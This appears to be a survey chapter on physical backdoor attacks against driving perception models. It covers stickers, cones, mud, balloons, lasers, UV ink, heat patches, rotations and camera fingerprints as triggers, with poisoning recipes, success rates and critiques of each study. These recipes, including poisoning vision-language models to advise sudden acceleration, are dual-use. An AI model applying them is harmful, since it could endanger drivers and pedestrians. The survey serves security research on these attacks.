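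The exact position of the sticker seems to matter less. Dunnett and colleagues also trained detectors with the square at random positions on the sign. BadDet+ then made 62% of the real stickered signs disappear on FCOS, 63% on Faster R-CNN, 77% on DINO and 69% on YOLOv5. The attack was clearly less effective than with fixed positions only on DINO. An attacker who trains this way does not have to decide in advance where the sticker will go.

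These rates are for single video frames and do not separate near frames from far ones. A car that tracks a sign over time may still recognise it from the frames in which the attack fails.

### Whether pasted triggers work on real signs

Dunnett and colleagues' results on misclassification seem to contradict those of Doan and colleagues. The next table shows the results on real signs with stickers. BadDet, the attack by Chan and colleagues, is ordinary poisoning with pasted triggers and changed labels.

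| Detector | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, TDR | MORPHING, ASR | MORPHING, TDR | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80% | 81% | 77% | 83% | 85% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94% | 99% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 27% |
| DINO | 80% | 22% | 42% | 34% | 82% | 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% | 22% | 74% | 30% | 68% | 31% |

Judged by attack success rate (ASR) alone, pasted triggers worked well on real signs and outperformed MORPHING on every detector. Doan and colleagues concluded the opposite.

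The answer depends partly on what counts as success. On Faster R-CNN, BadDet added the wrong label to 94% of the signs, but the detector also gave 99% of them the correct label, so at least 93% had both and at most 1% had only the wrong one. If an attack has to remove the correct label, ordinary poisoning failed on Faster R-CNN and mostly failed on FCOS, where at most 19% of signs lost it. MORPHING has the same weakness on these two detectors, so the stricter definition does not restore its advantage.

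With BadDet, at least 58% of the signs on DINO and 60% on YOLOv5 got the wrong label and lost the right one. On YOLOv5, BadDet beat BadDet+ on both measures. An attacker who controls only the data can therefore make some detectors misread real signs by poisoning enough of it. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that BadDet is effective only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50%.

They explain the difference between detectors by how training matches predictions to objects. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several predicted boxes to each object, so some can keep the old label while others learn the new one. They say that DINO and YOLO match only one, which concentrates the training on it. This is true of DINO, but YOLOv5 also matches several. Their other explanation, that YOLOv5's loss penalises even a modest score for a wrong class, is more convincing for that detector. The attacker's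 edited annotation makes the true class count as wrong. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives little weight to scores that are already nearly right.

The reasons for MORPHING's poor results are less clear. Both groups used the same recordings of stickered signs, so the difference probably comes mostly from training. Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt the disappearance version because they wanted signs of every class to vanish. They grouped the signs into broad classes, while the demonstrations by Doan and colleagues specifically target the 110 km/h sign. Dunnett and colleagues also kept the default poisoning rate, although the number of signs that MORPHING adds depends on how much empty space the images contain. BadDet+ had an advantage because they started with a detector that they had already trained on clean traffic signs. Each group found its own attack the best, and an independent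 comparison would be more informative than either result.

In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, MORPHING's misclassification ASR was higher on real stickers than on pasted ones for all four detectors, rising from 60% to 77% on FCOS and from 22% to 42% on DINO. BadDet's fell on all four, for example from 93% to 80% on FCOS and from 94% to 80% on DINO. Both attacks were tested on the same two test sets, so the opposite trends cannot be explained simply by the real signs being easier or harder. Training on photographs of real triggers, as MORPHING does, may well help a backdoor carry over to real objects, although MORPHING's overall success was low in these tests.

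### Why pasting worked better on faces

In Wenger and colleagues' face experiments, models trained on pasted-on sunglasses and bandanas responded almost as well to real ones. The amount of poisoned data does not explain why signs were harder, since Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of their images and BadDet+ poisoned half.

Size probably explains more. Sunglasses are large, and a real pair covered about the same pixels as a pasted one. A sticky note covers a small part of a sign, and it becomes six times as wide in the image as the car drives from 60 m to 10 m. Dunnett and colleagues scaled the pasted square to the sign, but never below 4 pixels. By the estimate above, a real note is smaller than that in the most distant frames, so the detector has to respond to triggers smaller than any in its training data. Training at a single fixed size would make this worse, and *Robust Backdoor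 Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* criticises earlier attacks on detectors for ignoring distance in this way.

A pasted square also has the same colour in every image, while a real note is bright in the sun and dull under a tree. The analysis that Dunnett and colleagues give of their own attack helps to show why this matters. They assume that the trigger adds its own component $t$ to the features that the network extracts from a sign. In their model, the attack changes the weights for the class "stop" by an amount $\Delta$ that acts on this component only. The score for "stop" then changes by

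$$\Delta\cdot t<0$$

when the trigger is present, and hardly at all when it is absent. A real note in the shade produces a somewhat different component $t'$, and the score falls only as far as $\Delta\cdot t'$ takes it. Suppose that "stop" normally scores 3 points above the detection threshold and that the pasted square lowers it by 6. If a real note has 40% of that effect, it lowers the score by 2.4 points, and the detector still reports the stop sign.

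A face classifier gives only one answer per image, so the target class has to beat the true class only once. A detector makes many overlapping predictions for each sign, and a disappearance attack has to suppress all of them. If five boxes covered a sign and the trigger suppressed each one independently with a probability of 98.5%, the sign would vanish 93% of the time. If that probability fell to 90%, the sign would vanish only 59% of the time. Real predictions are not independent, because they come from nearly the same pixels, so the true effect is smaller. Even so, a modest weakening of the trigger that a face classifier might tolerate can leave a stop sign visible to a detector.

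## Cones, lane markings and roadside objects in driving models

A lane detector affects a car's movement more directly than a stop sign detector does, because a lane-keeping system continuously steers by the lane detector's output. When a backdoored detector mislabels a stop sign, the car's planning software still determines how the car responds.

### How a wrong lane becomes a steering error

A lane detector turns a camera image into a list of lane boundaries, each a series of points $l_i=\{p_1,\dots,p_m\}$. Some models classify each pixel as boundary or not. Others find the most likely boundary position in each row of the image, fit a polynomial curve, or adjust preset lines. Because the output is a shape, an attacker has to change coordinates instead of a class label.

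A simple lane-keeping controller aims for the middle of the car's own lane. Suppose a backdoor shifts every lane point 60 pixels to the right. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the pinhole formula gives a sideways error of $60Z/1200=0.05Z$ at distance $Z$, which is 25 cm at 5 m and 1.5 m at 30 m. The detected lane therefore points about 3 degrees to the right of the real one. A 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it would reach the line after 17 m, or 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

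*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines four errors that an attacker can train into a lane detector. The detector can miss all the lane boundaries, shift them sideways, rotate them about their starting points, or straighten them so that the car drives straight on in a bend. A car can alert the driver when lanes are missing, but shifted lanes look like normal output.

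### Two traffic cones

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor in a lane detector. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, close together in the next lane near the boundary. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers found no such pair in the traffic datasets they inspected. The attacker supplies or annotates data and does not know which type of lane detector the victim will train.

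In the dirty-label version, the attacker inserts the cones into training images and redraws a lane boundary in the wrong direction. The clean-annotation version uses the image-scaling trick described earlier. A reviewer sees, for example, a right-hand bend with correct boundaries and no cones. When the training software shrinks the picture, the scene becomes a left-hand bend with cones, still annotated as a right-hand bend. The hidden and visible scenes are completely different, so the shrink-and-enlarge check should expose this version easily.

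To measure the error, Han and colleagues draw two lines from the car's position $P_s$, one to the correct destination $P_g$ and one to the predicted destination $P_t$. Each destination is the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two boundaries. The rotation angle is the angle between the lines:

$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}.$$

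The experiments used TuSimple, a collection of motorway pictures with 3,626 training images, and each model was tested on 50 images with the cones. The table gives the average rotation angles.

| Model | No backdoor | Wrong annotations, 20 images | Wrong annotations, 100 images | Correct annotations, left bend becomes right | Correct annotations, right bend becomes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
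| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 30.3° | 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 21.5° | 21.3° |

Twenty wrongly annotated images, 0.6% of the training set, had nearly as much effect as 100. On images without cones, the angles barely changed. The clean-annotation result for UltraFast is surprising because that model shrinks its images with the Pillow library, whose current versions blend neighbouring pixels. This blending normally defeats scaling attacks, and Han and colleagues do not explain why theirs worked.

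These angles are measured in the camera image, so they overstate the change of direction on the road. For the camera in the earlier example, mounted 1.5 m above the road with the horizon halfway up an image 720 pixels high, an angle of 23 degrees moves a destination 30 m ahead about 3.2 m sideways. That is nearly the width of a lane, but a turn of only 6 degrees.

An average also does not show how often the attack works, since an average of 25 degrees could mean 25 degrees in every image, or 50 in half of them and none in the rest. Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96%, but their appendix reports a very low rate under a conventional measure of attack success, which is based on how many lane points are wrong. They argue that this measure is misleading because it counts every lane boundary in the image, while the attack changes only the boundaries of the car's own lane.

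They then tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, drove off the road and hit some trees. This shows that a real trigger can cause a crash. However, they present the road tests as pictures and videos, without saying how many runs they made or how many failed.

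### Mud on the road or the lens

An attacker using cones has to put them in the right place. Zhang and colleagues wanted a trigger that works anywhere in the picture, so they chose mud. Their attack, BadLANE, collects shades of brown from photographs of mud and scatters 900 brown pixels in an irregular shape within a square 100 pixels wide. The shape and position change from one training image to the next, so the model learns to respond to a patch of brown pixels instead of a fixed pattern.

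To prepare the backdoor for sunlight, shadow, rain and snow, they train a generator to produce triggers that carry the effects of these conditions. It minimizes

$$D(x+t_m,\ x+t_e)-\lambda\,D(x+t_m,\ x),$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $t_e$ is a mud trigger under one of the conditions, $t_m$ is the generated trigger and $D$ is the squared distance between the features that an untampered lane detector extracts from two images. The first term makes the generated trigger produce the same features as mud in that weather. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps those features distinct from the features of a clean image. The generator trains on many small tasks of this kind, an approach known as meta-learning. The attacker only poisons data, but needs to know the victim's type of model to choose that detector.

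The table compares BadLANE with the cone trigger on LaneATT. Both attacks poison 10% of the training images and shift the lanes by 60 pixels. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of the attacker's intended position.

| Change in the test images | Cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger in another position | 55% | 87% |
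| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

An ASR of around 50% here probably means that the trigger had no effect. On PolyLaneNet, a white square scored about 53% under every condition, including the unchanged one, probably because the measure also gives credit for image rows where neither the model nor the attacker's annotation has a lane point. The gain is clearer in the results for disappearing lanes, where BadLANE's ASR, averaged over all conditions, was 91 to 97% on the four models tested, compared with 34 to 47% for the cones.

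The generator and the random mud patches help with different problems. Without the generator, the average attack success rate (ASR) on LaneATT under changed light and weather fell from 93% to 83%. When Zhang and colleagues also replaced the mud with a brown square in a fixed position, the ASR under changes of viewpoint, position, shape and size fell from 92% to 71%. Because the mud's shape and placement changed together, random placement alone might explain much of the gain. The cones stayed in one place during training, but an attacker could vary their position too.

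In a physical test, Zhang and colleagues ran a small Jetbot robot at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track, 20 times in each setting. It left its lane in 90 to 95% of runs with A4-sized mud stickers on the track, 75 to 85% with dirt on the lens, and 5 to 10% with neither. The test measured success rates on a moving vehicle, though a very slow one. But the robot always ran the backdoored model, so the test does not show how often a lane detector without the backdoor would also fail with a dirty lens.

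Mud also makes false activation likely. Ten mud patterns that the model had never seen triggered the backdoor about as well as the attacker's own, so ordinary mud could trigger it too.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested the earlier attacks on CULane, a dataset with busier city scenes. BadLANE's attack success rate on LaneATT averaged 55% on CULane, compared with 90% on TuSimple. Their own attack, DBALD, uses a diffusion model to draw mud or a cone where changes to the image most affect the lane detector's loss. Its success rate averaged 76% on CULane.

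Liao and colleagues also photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night, and report an attack success rate of 57% on 100 pictures with the lane-shifting attack. If they used the same measure as in their other tests, this is weak evidence, because the least effective trigger on CULane scored 47% with the same model and attack. They give no result for an untampered model on the photographs.

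### A balloon and a written instruction

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. In some experimental driving systems, the answer is a recommended action, such as slowing down, which a conventional planner turns into movements. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) study backdoors in language models that make decisions for vehicles and robots. They trace the risk to fine-tuning, the step that adapts a general model to a particular task.

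Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, assume that the attacker supplies the finished model and so controls its training. They made the poisoned data in three steps:

1. **Add the trigger.** An image-editing model inserted an object, such as a balloon, into 3,000 street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset.
2. **Change the advice.** The untampered model described the safe action for each edited picture. A language model then rewrote the answer to recommend sudden acceleration or sudden braking.
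3. **Pair it with a normal example.** Each poisoned example had a partner, which combined the original picture with the untampered model's normal answer.

The pairs train the model to change its advice only when the object is present. When the researchers left out the normal examples, a model trained with a football as the trigger recommended acceleration for every ordinary picture. When they kept the pairs but used one fixed sentence instead of rewritten answers, it did so for 83% of ordinary pictures. With both the pairs and the rewritten answers, the rate was 0.5%.

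On edited test pictures, the ASR for sudden acceleration in LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 58% for a fire hydrant to 90% for a balloon. A further test used photographs of real objects: 25 with cones, 25 with footballs and 100 of people holding balloons. The model recommended acceleration in 92% of the balloon photographs. Across the three objects and both actions, the ASR was between 65% and 92%. A rate of 65% is impossible with 25 photographs, so the test that produced it must have used a different number.

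Ni and colleagues varied the distance and the number of people in view, expecting the attack to weaken as either increased. They show a failure in a scene crowded with bicycles, but give no success rates by distance or number of people. They tested only the model's written advice, so it is unknown whether a planner would have carried out an instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines graffiti on a wall with a driving question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. On edited nuScenes pictures, the combined trigger had an average attack success rate of 87% on a smaller model and 90% on a larger one. The translated question alone reached 85% and 95%, while graffiti alone reached 30% and 12%. The physical part of the trigger therefore contributes little, and an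 attacker on the street cannot change the language of the question. The success rates at individual poisoning rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 test cases.

A backdoor can also delay a model's answer. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses faint reflections, like those in glass or water, to make the model produce a very long response. The researchers added the reflections with software and did not test real ones.

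### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

Other driving systems contain a world model, which predicts the next few video frames. A second network uses the world model's internal representation of that future to choose waypoints, the positions the car should pass through. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks the world model by poisoning its fine-tuning data. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into four frames of a driving clip but leaves the next four unchanged, so the model learns to predict that such riders will disappear. The attacker doesn't alter the recorded routes that the second network learns to drive from.

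With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was absent from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests. In 90.3%, the system chose to drive on when it should have slowed or stopped, and both errors occurred together in 86.2%. That works out to the system choosing to drive on in about 55% of the tests where the rider still appeared in at least one predicted frame, so the false forecast may not be the only cause of the dangerous choice.

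Shuai and colleagues ran their tests on edited nuScenes clips, in which the car's choices do not affect what the camera records next. On a real road, the system would keep making new forecasts as the rider approached, and one correct forecast might still come in time to stop the car.

Some end-to-end systems use a single network to turn sensor data into a driving action. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) presents an attack on five such agents, which learn from recorded driving. The trigger is a specific pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles, and it makes the agent turn left suddenly. The researchers also trained the agents to ignore similar but harmless movements. They tested the attack in simulation. An attacker on a real road would have to coordinate several drivers.

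### How directly each error reaches the controls

| Attack | Error | What comes between the error and the controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Lane bends the wrong way | Lane-keeping controller | Edited images, two moving vehicles |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lanes shift, rotate, straighten or vanish | Lane-keeping controller | Edited images, small indoor robot |
| Liao and colleagues | Lanes shift, rotate or vanish | Lane-keeping controller | Edited images, photographs |
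| Ni and colleagues | Advice to accelerate or brake suddenly | Planner that interprets the advice | Edited images, photographs |
| Wang and colleagues | Text chosen by the attacker | Planner that interprets the text | Edited images |
| *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* | Late answer | Planner that waits for the answer | Edited images |
| Shuai and colleagues | Rider missing from the forecast, unsafe waypoints | Controller that follows the waypoints | Edited video clips |
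| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Sudden left turn | Little or nothing, since the model chooses the action | Simulation |

A vision-language model's bad advice must pass through a planner, which could reject it if other sensors detect an obstacle. A lane-keeping controller is less likely to reject a smooth lane that is a few degrees off course, and will steer to follow it. The error should end once the cones leave the camera's view, unless the car has already left its lane. Dirt on the lens stays in view, so it could keep causing the error.

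Errors in waypoints and driving actions are even harder to correct, but neither attack on them has been shown to work with a real trigger in front of a camera.

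## Triggers made of light, heat, ink or rotation

A sticker on a traffic sign affects every car that passes and remains as evidence until somebody removes it. Some researchers have therefore looked for triggers that an attacker can switch on and off, such as a laser spot, ink that glows only under a special lamp, or a patch of heat. Others add nothing to the scene, and their trigger is the angle of an ordinary object or the phone that takes the picture.

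### Laser spots on signs

A laser pointer sends out a narrow beam of one colour. A sign scatters this light in many directions, so a camera in front of the sign records a bright coloured spot even if the pointer is far away. The spot lasts only while the attacker holds down the button.

In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker can only supply data. They took 16,130 cropped pictures of Chinese road signs, digitally drew a laser spot on 5% of them, and labelled those as "stop and yield" signs. They then trained a classifier on all the pictures. To test it, one person aimed a red, green or blue laser pointer at a real sign from more than 30 m away, while another photographed the sign from 5 to 30 m away. This produced LaserMark, a public collection containing 676 photographs of signs with real laser spots.

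In the first version of the attack, all the drawn spots were in the centre of the sign, and the attack success rate (ASR) was below 40% for every colour. The ASR here is the share of LaserMark photographs that the model classified as "stop and yield", excluding photographs of signs that really belonged to that class. The researchers then adjusted the position, size, opacity and central brightness of the drawn spots, and random positions made the biggest difference. The final ASR was 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and a classifier without the backdoor never gave the target label.

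These rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the settings by testing them on the same 676 photographs. An attacker would need a similar set of photographs to choose settings this way. The settings also worked on three other networks, with ASRs from 71% to 99.5%, but those tests used the same photographs.

A backdoor trained on red spots responded to only 5% of green ones. When the researchers trained one model to read red spots as "stop and yield" and green spots as a speed limit, the attack success rates were 80% for red and 85% for green, so an attacker could choose the error by switching pointers.

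The main limit is probably sunlight, because the camera sees the laser light on top of the daylight the sign reflects. Suppose a 5-milliwatt pointer lights a circle 20 cm wide on a 60 cm sign, the relative size that worked best for the drawn red and green spots. The laser adds about 0.16 watts per square metre, while direct sunlight in the same part of the spectrum provides roughly 150, so the spot would be invisible. It would show up better in shade or with a stronger or more tightly focused beam. Xu, Chen and colleagues do not give the power of their pointers or the light levels. They write that lasers withstand intense light, rain and fog, but they did not test these conditions separately. Their failures included spots that were too dim or too bright.

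Distance weakens a laser beam much less than it weakens ordinary light, but it makes aiming harder. At 30 m, turning the pointer by half a degree moves the spot 26 cm, almost half the width of the sign. The tests used still photographs cropped to the sign, so they do not show whether someone could keep the spot on the sign as a car approaches, or whether a detector that has to find the sign first would respond the same way.

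### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink absorbs ultraviolet light, which people can hardly see, and gives off visible light. *FIGhost* uses an ink that is transparent in normal conditions and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker paints a heart on the sign in advance and switches on the lamp when the intended car approaches. The camera records a red heart, which people can also see but might take for graffiti. The researchers chose the heart after scoring real graffiti on signs for features such as ease of drawing and how much it interferes with reading the sign.

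The attacker in this study controls the training and publishes the finished model. To make the poisoned images, the researchers photographed the glowing heart at different distances, light levels and lamp strengths. They used video interpolation, which generates the frames between two pictures, to fill in the conditions they had not photographed. They then pasted the hearts onto pictures of signs. For a sign whose bounding box has height $h$ and width $w$, they made the heart

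$$s=\frac{hw}{4h+2w}$$

wide, so that it would fit even on a triangular sign. On a sign 60 cm wide and tall, the heart is 10 cm wide and its bounding square covers less than 3% of the sign's box.

They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models on 104 photographs, with the phone and a 120-watt lamp both 5 m from the sign. The attacks had three goals: to hide a sign, to make a blank board look like a stop sign, and to make other signs look like stop signs. The ASR was between 94% and 100% in every case. When the goal was to hide a speed limit sign, for example, a vision-language model's answer was that there was no sign and that the car should continue as before.

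The detectors had an easier task than they would on a road, because their training pictures were cropped closely around a single sign. Their mean average precision (mAP) on clean pictures was above 99. The study gives no results for untampered models on the photographs with the glowing heart, so it is unclear how many errors the heart would cause by itself.

Ambient light weakens the attack because it makes the glow harder to see. The table gives the ASR for making signs look like stop signs.

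| Conditions | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| 3,000 lux | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Sunny weather | 95% | 96% | 94% |

Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, far above the levels in these measurements. The rates were higher in sunny weather than at 2,000 lux, which suggests that the sign was in shade or the sun was low.

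The ASR also fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 m from the sign. Moving the lamp up to 5 m away made almost no difference, but the researchers warn that the attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 m away. They suggest hiding the lamp in roadside bushes or carrying it on a drone. They criticise laser triggers because people can trace the visible light back to the attacker. Ultraviolet light avoids this problem, but the attacker has to touch the sign beforehand and then bring a powerful lamp fairly close to it.

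### Patches of heat

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off. Warmer objects generally give off more, so the camera works in complete darkness, and a printed pattern at the same temperature as its surroundings barely shows. The camera converts temperature into shades of grey. In a simple version, the coldest point in the scene becomes 0 (black) and the hottest becomes 255 (white):

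$$p=255\,\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T_{\max}-T_{\min}}.$$

A trigger's grey level in the image can change while its temperature stays the same. If the scene ranges from 10 to 40 °C, a patch at 32.5 °C has a grey level of 191. If a car with a 70 °C exhaust pipe then drives into view and the camera rescales the grey levels, the same patch drops to 96.

*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou et al., 2024) was the first study of backdoors in thermal object detectors. In its object-affecting attack, a patch on a car or person changes the detector's output for that object. In its range-affecting attack, one patch changes the output for every object within a certain distance in the image. Either attack can make the detector label cars as people or miss them.

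They first added the patches with software, poisoning 20% of the images. In the object-affecting attack, a patch with a grey level of 192 and a fifth of the object's width and height had an ASR of 97.9%, but it reduced detection accuracy on ordinary images by 5.6 percentage points for people and 3.4 for cars. A patch half as wide had about the same ASR but reduced accuracy for people by 36 points, perhaps because small warm patches are common in thermal pictures. A patch twice as wide as the first reduced accuracy by less than one point. The range-affecting attack used a strip 6 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. It had an ASR of 96.6% and reduced accuracy by about one point.

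A coloured trigger is a poor choice for thermal images. When Yin and colleagues applied the attacks from BadDet to such images, the misclassification attack on single objects succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 97% for their own version.

Yin and colleagues also used temperature as a control. In digital examples, one backdoor activated only when the patch was dark, with a grey level between 0 and 63. Another affected objects up to 80 pixels away when the strip was black and up to 160 when it was white. An attacker could in principle choose the effect by heating or cooling the trigger, but the rescaling described above would make this hard to control in a changing scene. They also tested backdoors on grey levels other than those used in training, and advise choosing levels that generalise well.

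Yin and colleagues tested the attack physically with a thermal camera at a road intersection and in a car park. They report a best ASR of 98.4%, which shows that real heat can activate the backdoor, but this was not the typical result. Timing is less precise than with light because an object needs time to warm up or cool down.

### Rotated objects

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose rotation as a trigger partly because a sign's tilt barely changes as a car approaches, even though the sign grows in the image. They rotated pictures of stop signs, labelled them as 20 km/h speed limit signs, and added them to a training set of about 39,000 pictures of German traffic signs. The attacker does not need to know anything about the model.

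They then rotated a real stop sign, measured its tilt with a phone's level app, and photographed it 30 times at each angle. The table gives the share of these photographs that the model classified as the speed limit sign.

| Poisoned images | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 (0.01%) | 0% | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| About 10 (0.025%) | 24% | 71% | 90% | 86% |
| About 20 (0.05%) | 52% | 88% | 94% | 88% |

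Twenty images are very few for a physical trigger, and the attacker does not have to make or attach anything. The 15-degree rotation was the weakest trigger, probably because many ordinary signs lean slightly. The photographs show one sign against one background, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on other roads.

The tilt also has to look plausible. A sign can come loose in a storm or after a collision, but a stop sign turned by 45 degrees looks odd, and road workers would probably straighten it. Bottles often lie on their side, so a bottle turned by 90 degrees would attract no attention but would often set off the backdoor by accident. People regularly tilt their heads by 15 degrees, but rarely by 90 in front of a door camera. Some signs, such as arrows that point left or right, are unsuitable because turning them changes their meaning.

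Developers sometimes rotate training images at random so that a model learns to recognise tilted objects. This form of data augmentation can remove the backdoor, but only if the rotations cover the attacker's angle. The next table gives the ASR on digitally rotated stop signs when 0.025% of the images are poisoned.

| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
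|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 73% | 79% | 86% |
| Up to 15° either way | 0% | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Up to 30° either way | 0% | 0% | 73% | 97% |
| Up to 45° either way | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

When the random rotation covers the trigger angle, the training data includes many correctly labelled stop signs at that angle, and they outweigh the few poisoned ones. Otherwise, almost all the stop signs at that angle are poisoned. The random rotation also turns the poisoned pictures, which can make the backdoor respond to more angles. In a version of the attack that used signs of every class, a 90-degree backdoor normally had an ASR of at least 50% between 75 and 110 degrees. With random rotation of up to 45 degrees, this range widened to between 60 and 135 degrees.

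Augmentation can also move the backdoor to another angle. Suppose the trigger is a 30-degree rotation and training rotates every picture by up to 45 degrees either way. Correctly labelled signs then appear at tilts of up to 45 degrees, while poisoned ones appear at tilts of up to 75, so the steepest tilts occur only with the wrong label. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the backdoor stopped working at 30 degrees but had an ASR of at least 50% between 65 and 80 degrees. A developer who tested only the original angle would think the backdoor was gone. Random rotation through the full circle removed it at every angle, but this can lower clean accuracy, especially for signs whose meaning depends on direction.

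Wu and colleagues also attacked an object detector by pasting rotated bottles into training pictures. When they labelled the bottles as people, the detector mistook 94 to 99% of rotated test bottles for people at a poisoning rate of 1%. When they trained the detector to miss rotated bottles instead, it missed 95% of those turned by 90 degrees, only 15 percentage points more than a detector without a backdoor. Augmentation helped less here because it rotates the whole picture, so the bottle stays tilted relative to its surroundings. The researchers also show a real bottle activating both kinds of backdoor on video, but give no success rates.

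A smaller tilt can work if the attacker controls the whole dataset. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a 16-degree rotation as the trigger in 5% of the images. They rotated all the others by a random angle of up to 10 degrees and kept their correct labels, which taught the model to ignore slight tilts. The ASR on digitally rotated traffic signs was 99.97%, although angles near 16 degrees also activated the backdoor fairly often. They also photographed real signs with an iPhone. The model classified every photograph at the trigger angle as the target class and those at other angles correctly, but the paper does not report the number of photographs.

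Li and colleagues had proposed flipping or shrinking images as a defence, but in *BATT* a change of this kind is the trigger.

### The phone as the trigger

Every camera leaves faint traces in its pictures. Some come from the sensor, because its pixels do not all respond equally to light. If a pixel should have a brightness of $I_0$, the camera records approximately

$$I=I_0(1+K)+\text{noise},$$

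where $K$ is a small deviation that belongs to that pixel. With $K=0.005$, a brightness of 200 becomes 201. *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020) describes this pattern as a unique fingerprint of the sensor, but so weak that extracting it often takes dozens of pictures. Other traces come from the camera's software, which fills in missing colour values, adjusts the colours and compresses the file.

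Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, used the traces a camera leaves in its pictures as a trigger. They photographed ten kinds of object with ten models of phone, taking 200 pictures of each kind with each phone. They chose one phone as the trigger and gave all its training pictures the target label, without changing any pixels. This poisoned 10% of the training set.

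Ordinary networks did not learn the backdoor well from the relabelled pictures, because they concentrate on the object and overlook the faint traces. Guo and colleagues therefore needed full control of the training, which had three steps:

1. **Identify the phone.** They trained a network to distinguish the trigger phone's pictures from those of the other phones.
2. **Build a teacher.** They put the part of this network that extracts camera traces into a second network, together with filters that emphasise edges, where phones differ in how they fill in colours. They trained this second network on the poisoned data.
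3. **Train a student.** They trained a network with an ordinary architecture to give the same labels and imitate the teacher's internal features. The finished model then has no unusual parts that a customer might notice.

On four common architectures, between 91% and 99.8% of new pictures from the trigger phone got the target label. For pictures of objects outside the ten categories, the rate was between 95% and 99.9%. Accuracy on pictures from the other phones stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a clean model's.

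However, the network is more likely to have learned the phone's image processing, which other phones of the same model share, than the individual phone's sensor pattern. That pattern depends on a pixel's position, and the researchers used software to crop each object from wherever it was in the picture. They used only one phone of each model, so they could not tell which of the two the network had learned. If the processing is the trigger, anyone with the same model of phone could set off the backdoor by accident.

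The attack is also practical only against systems where users take pictures with their own phones, such as an identity check in an app, because an attacker normally can't choose the camera in a car or above an office door.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Visible to people | Control over timing | What the attacker needs | Tests with a real camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser spot | Yes, while the laser is on | Immediate | Laser pointer and a clear view of the sign | 676 photographs of many kinds of sign |
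| Fluorescent ink | Yes, while the lamp is on | Immediate, once the ink is on the sign | Ink, access to the sign and a lamp nearby | 104 photographs, with further tests of light, weather and distance |
| Heat | The heat is invisible, but its source may not be | Slow | Something warm or cold, and a victim with a thermal camera | Two outdoor locations, ASR of up to 98.4% |
| Rotation | Yes, but it may look accidental | The attacker has to turn the object | An object that can turn | 30 photographs per angle of one stop sign, a few other signs and a bottle |
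| Phone | No | The attacker chooses when to use the phone | The right phone and a system that accepts its pictures | Photographs from ten phones |

Abbasi and colleagues write that making a digital trigger blended into an image harder to see often makes it less able to survive physical changes. The laser and the ink avoid this trade-off because they are conspicuous for only a few seconds. But the attacker or their equipment has to be near the sign at the right moment, whereas someone who uses a sticker can put it up and leave.

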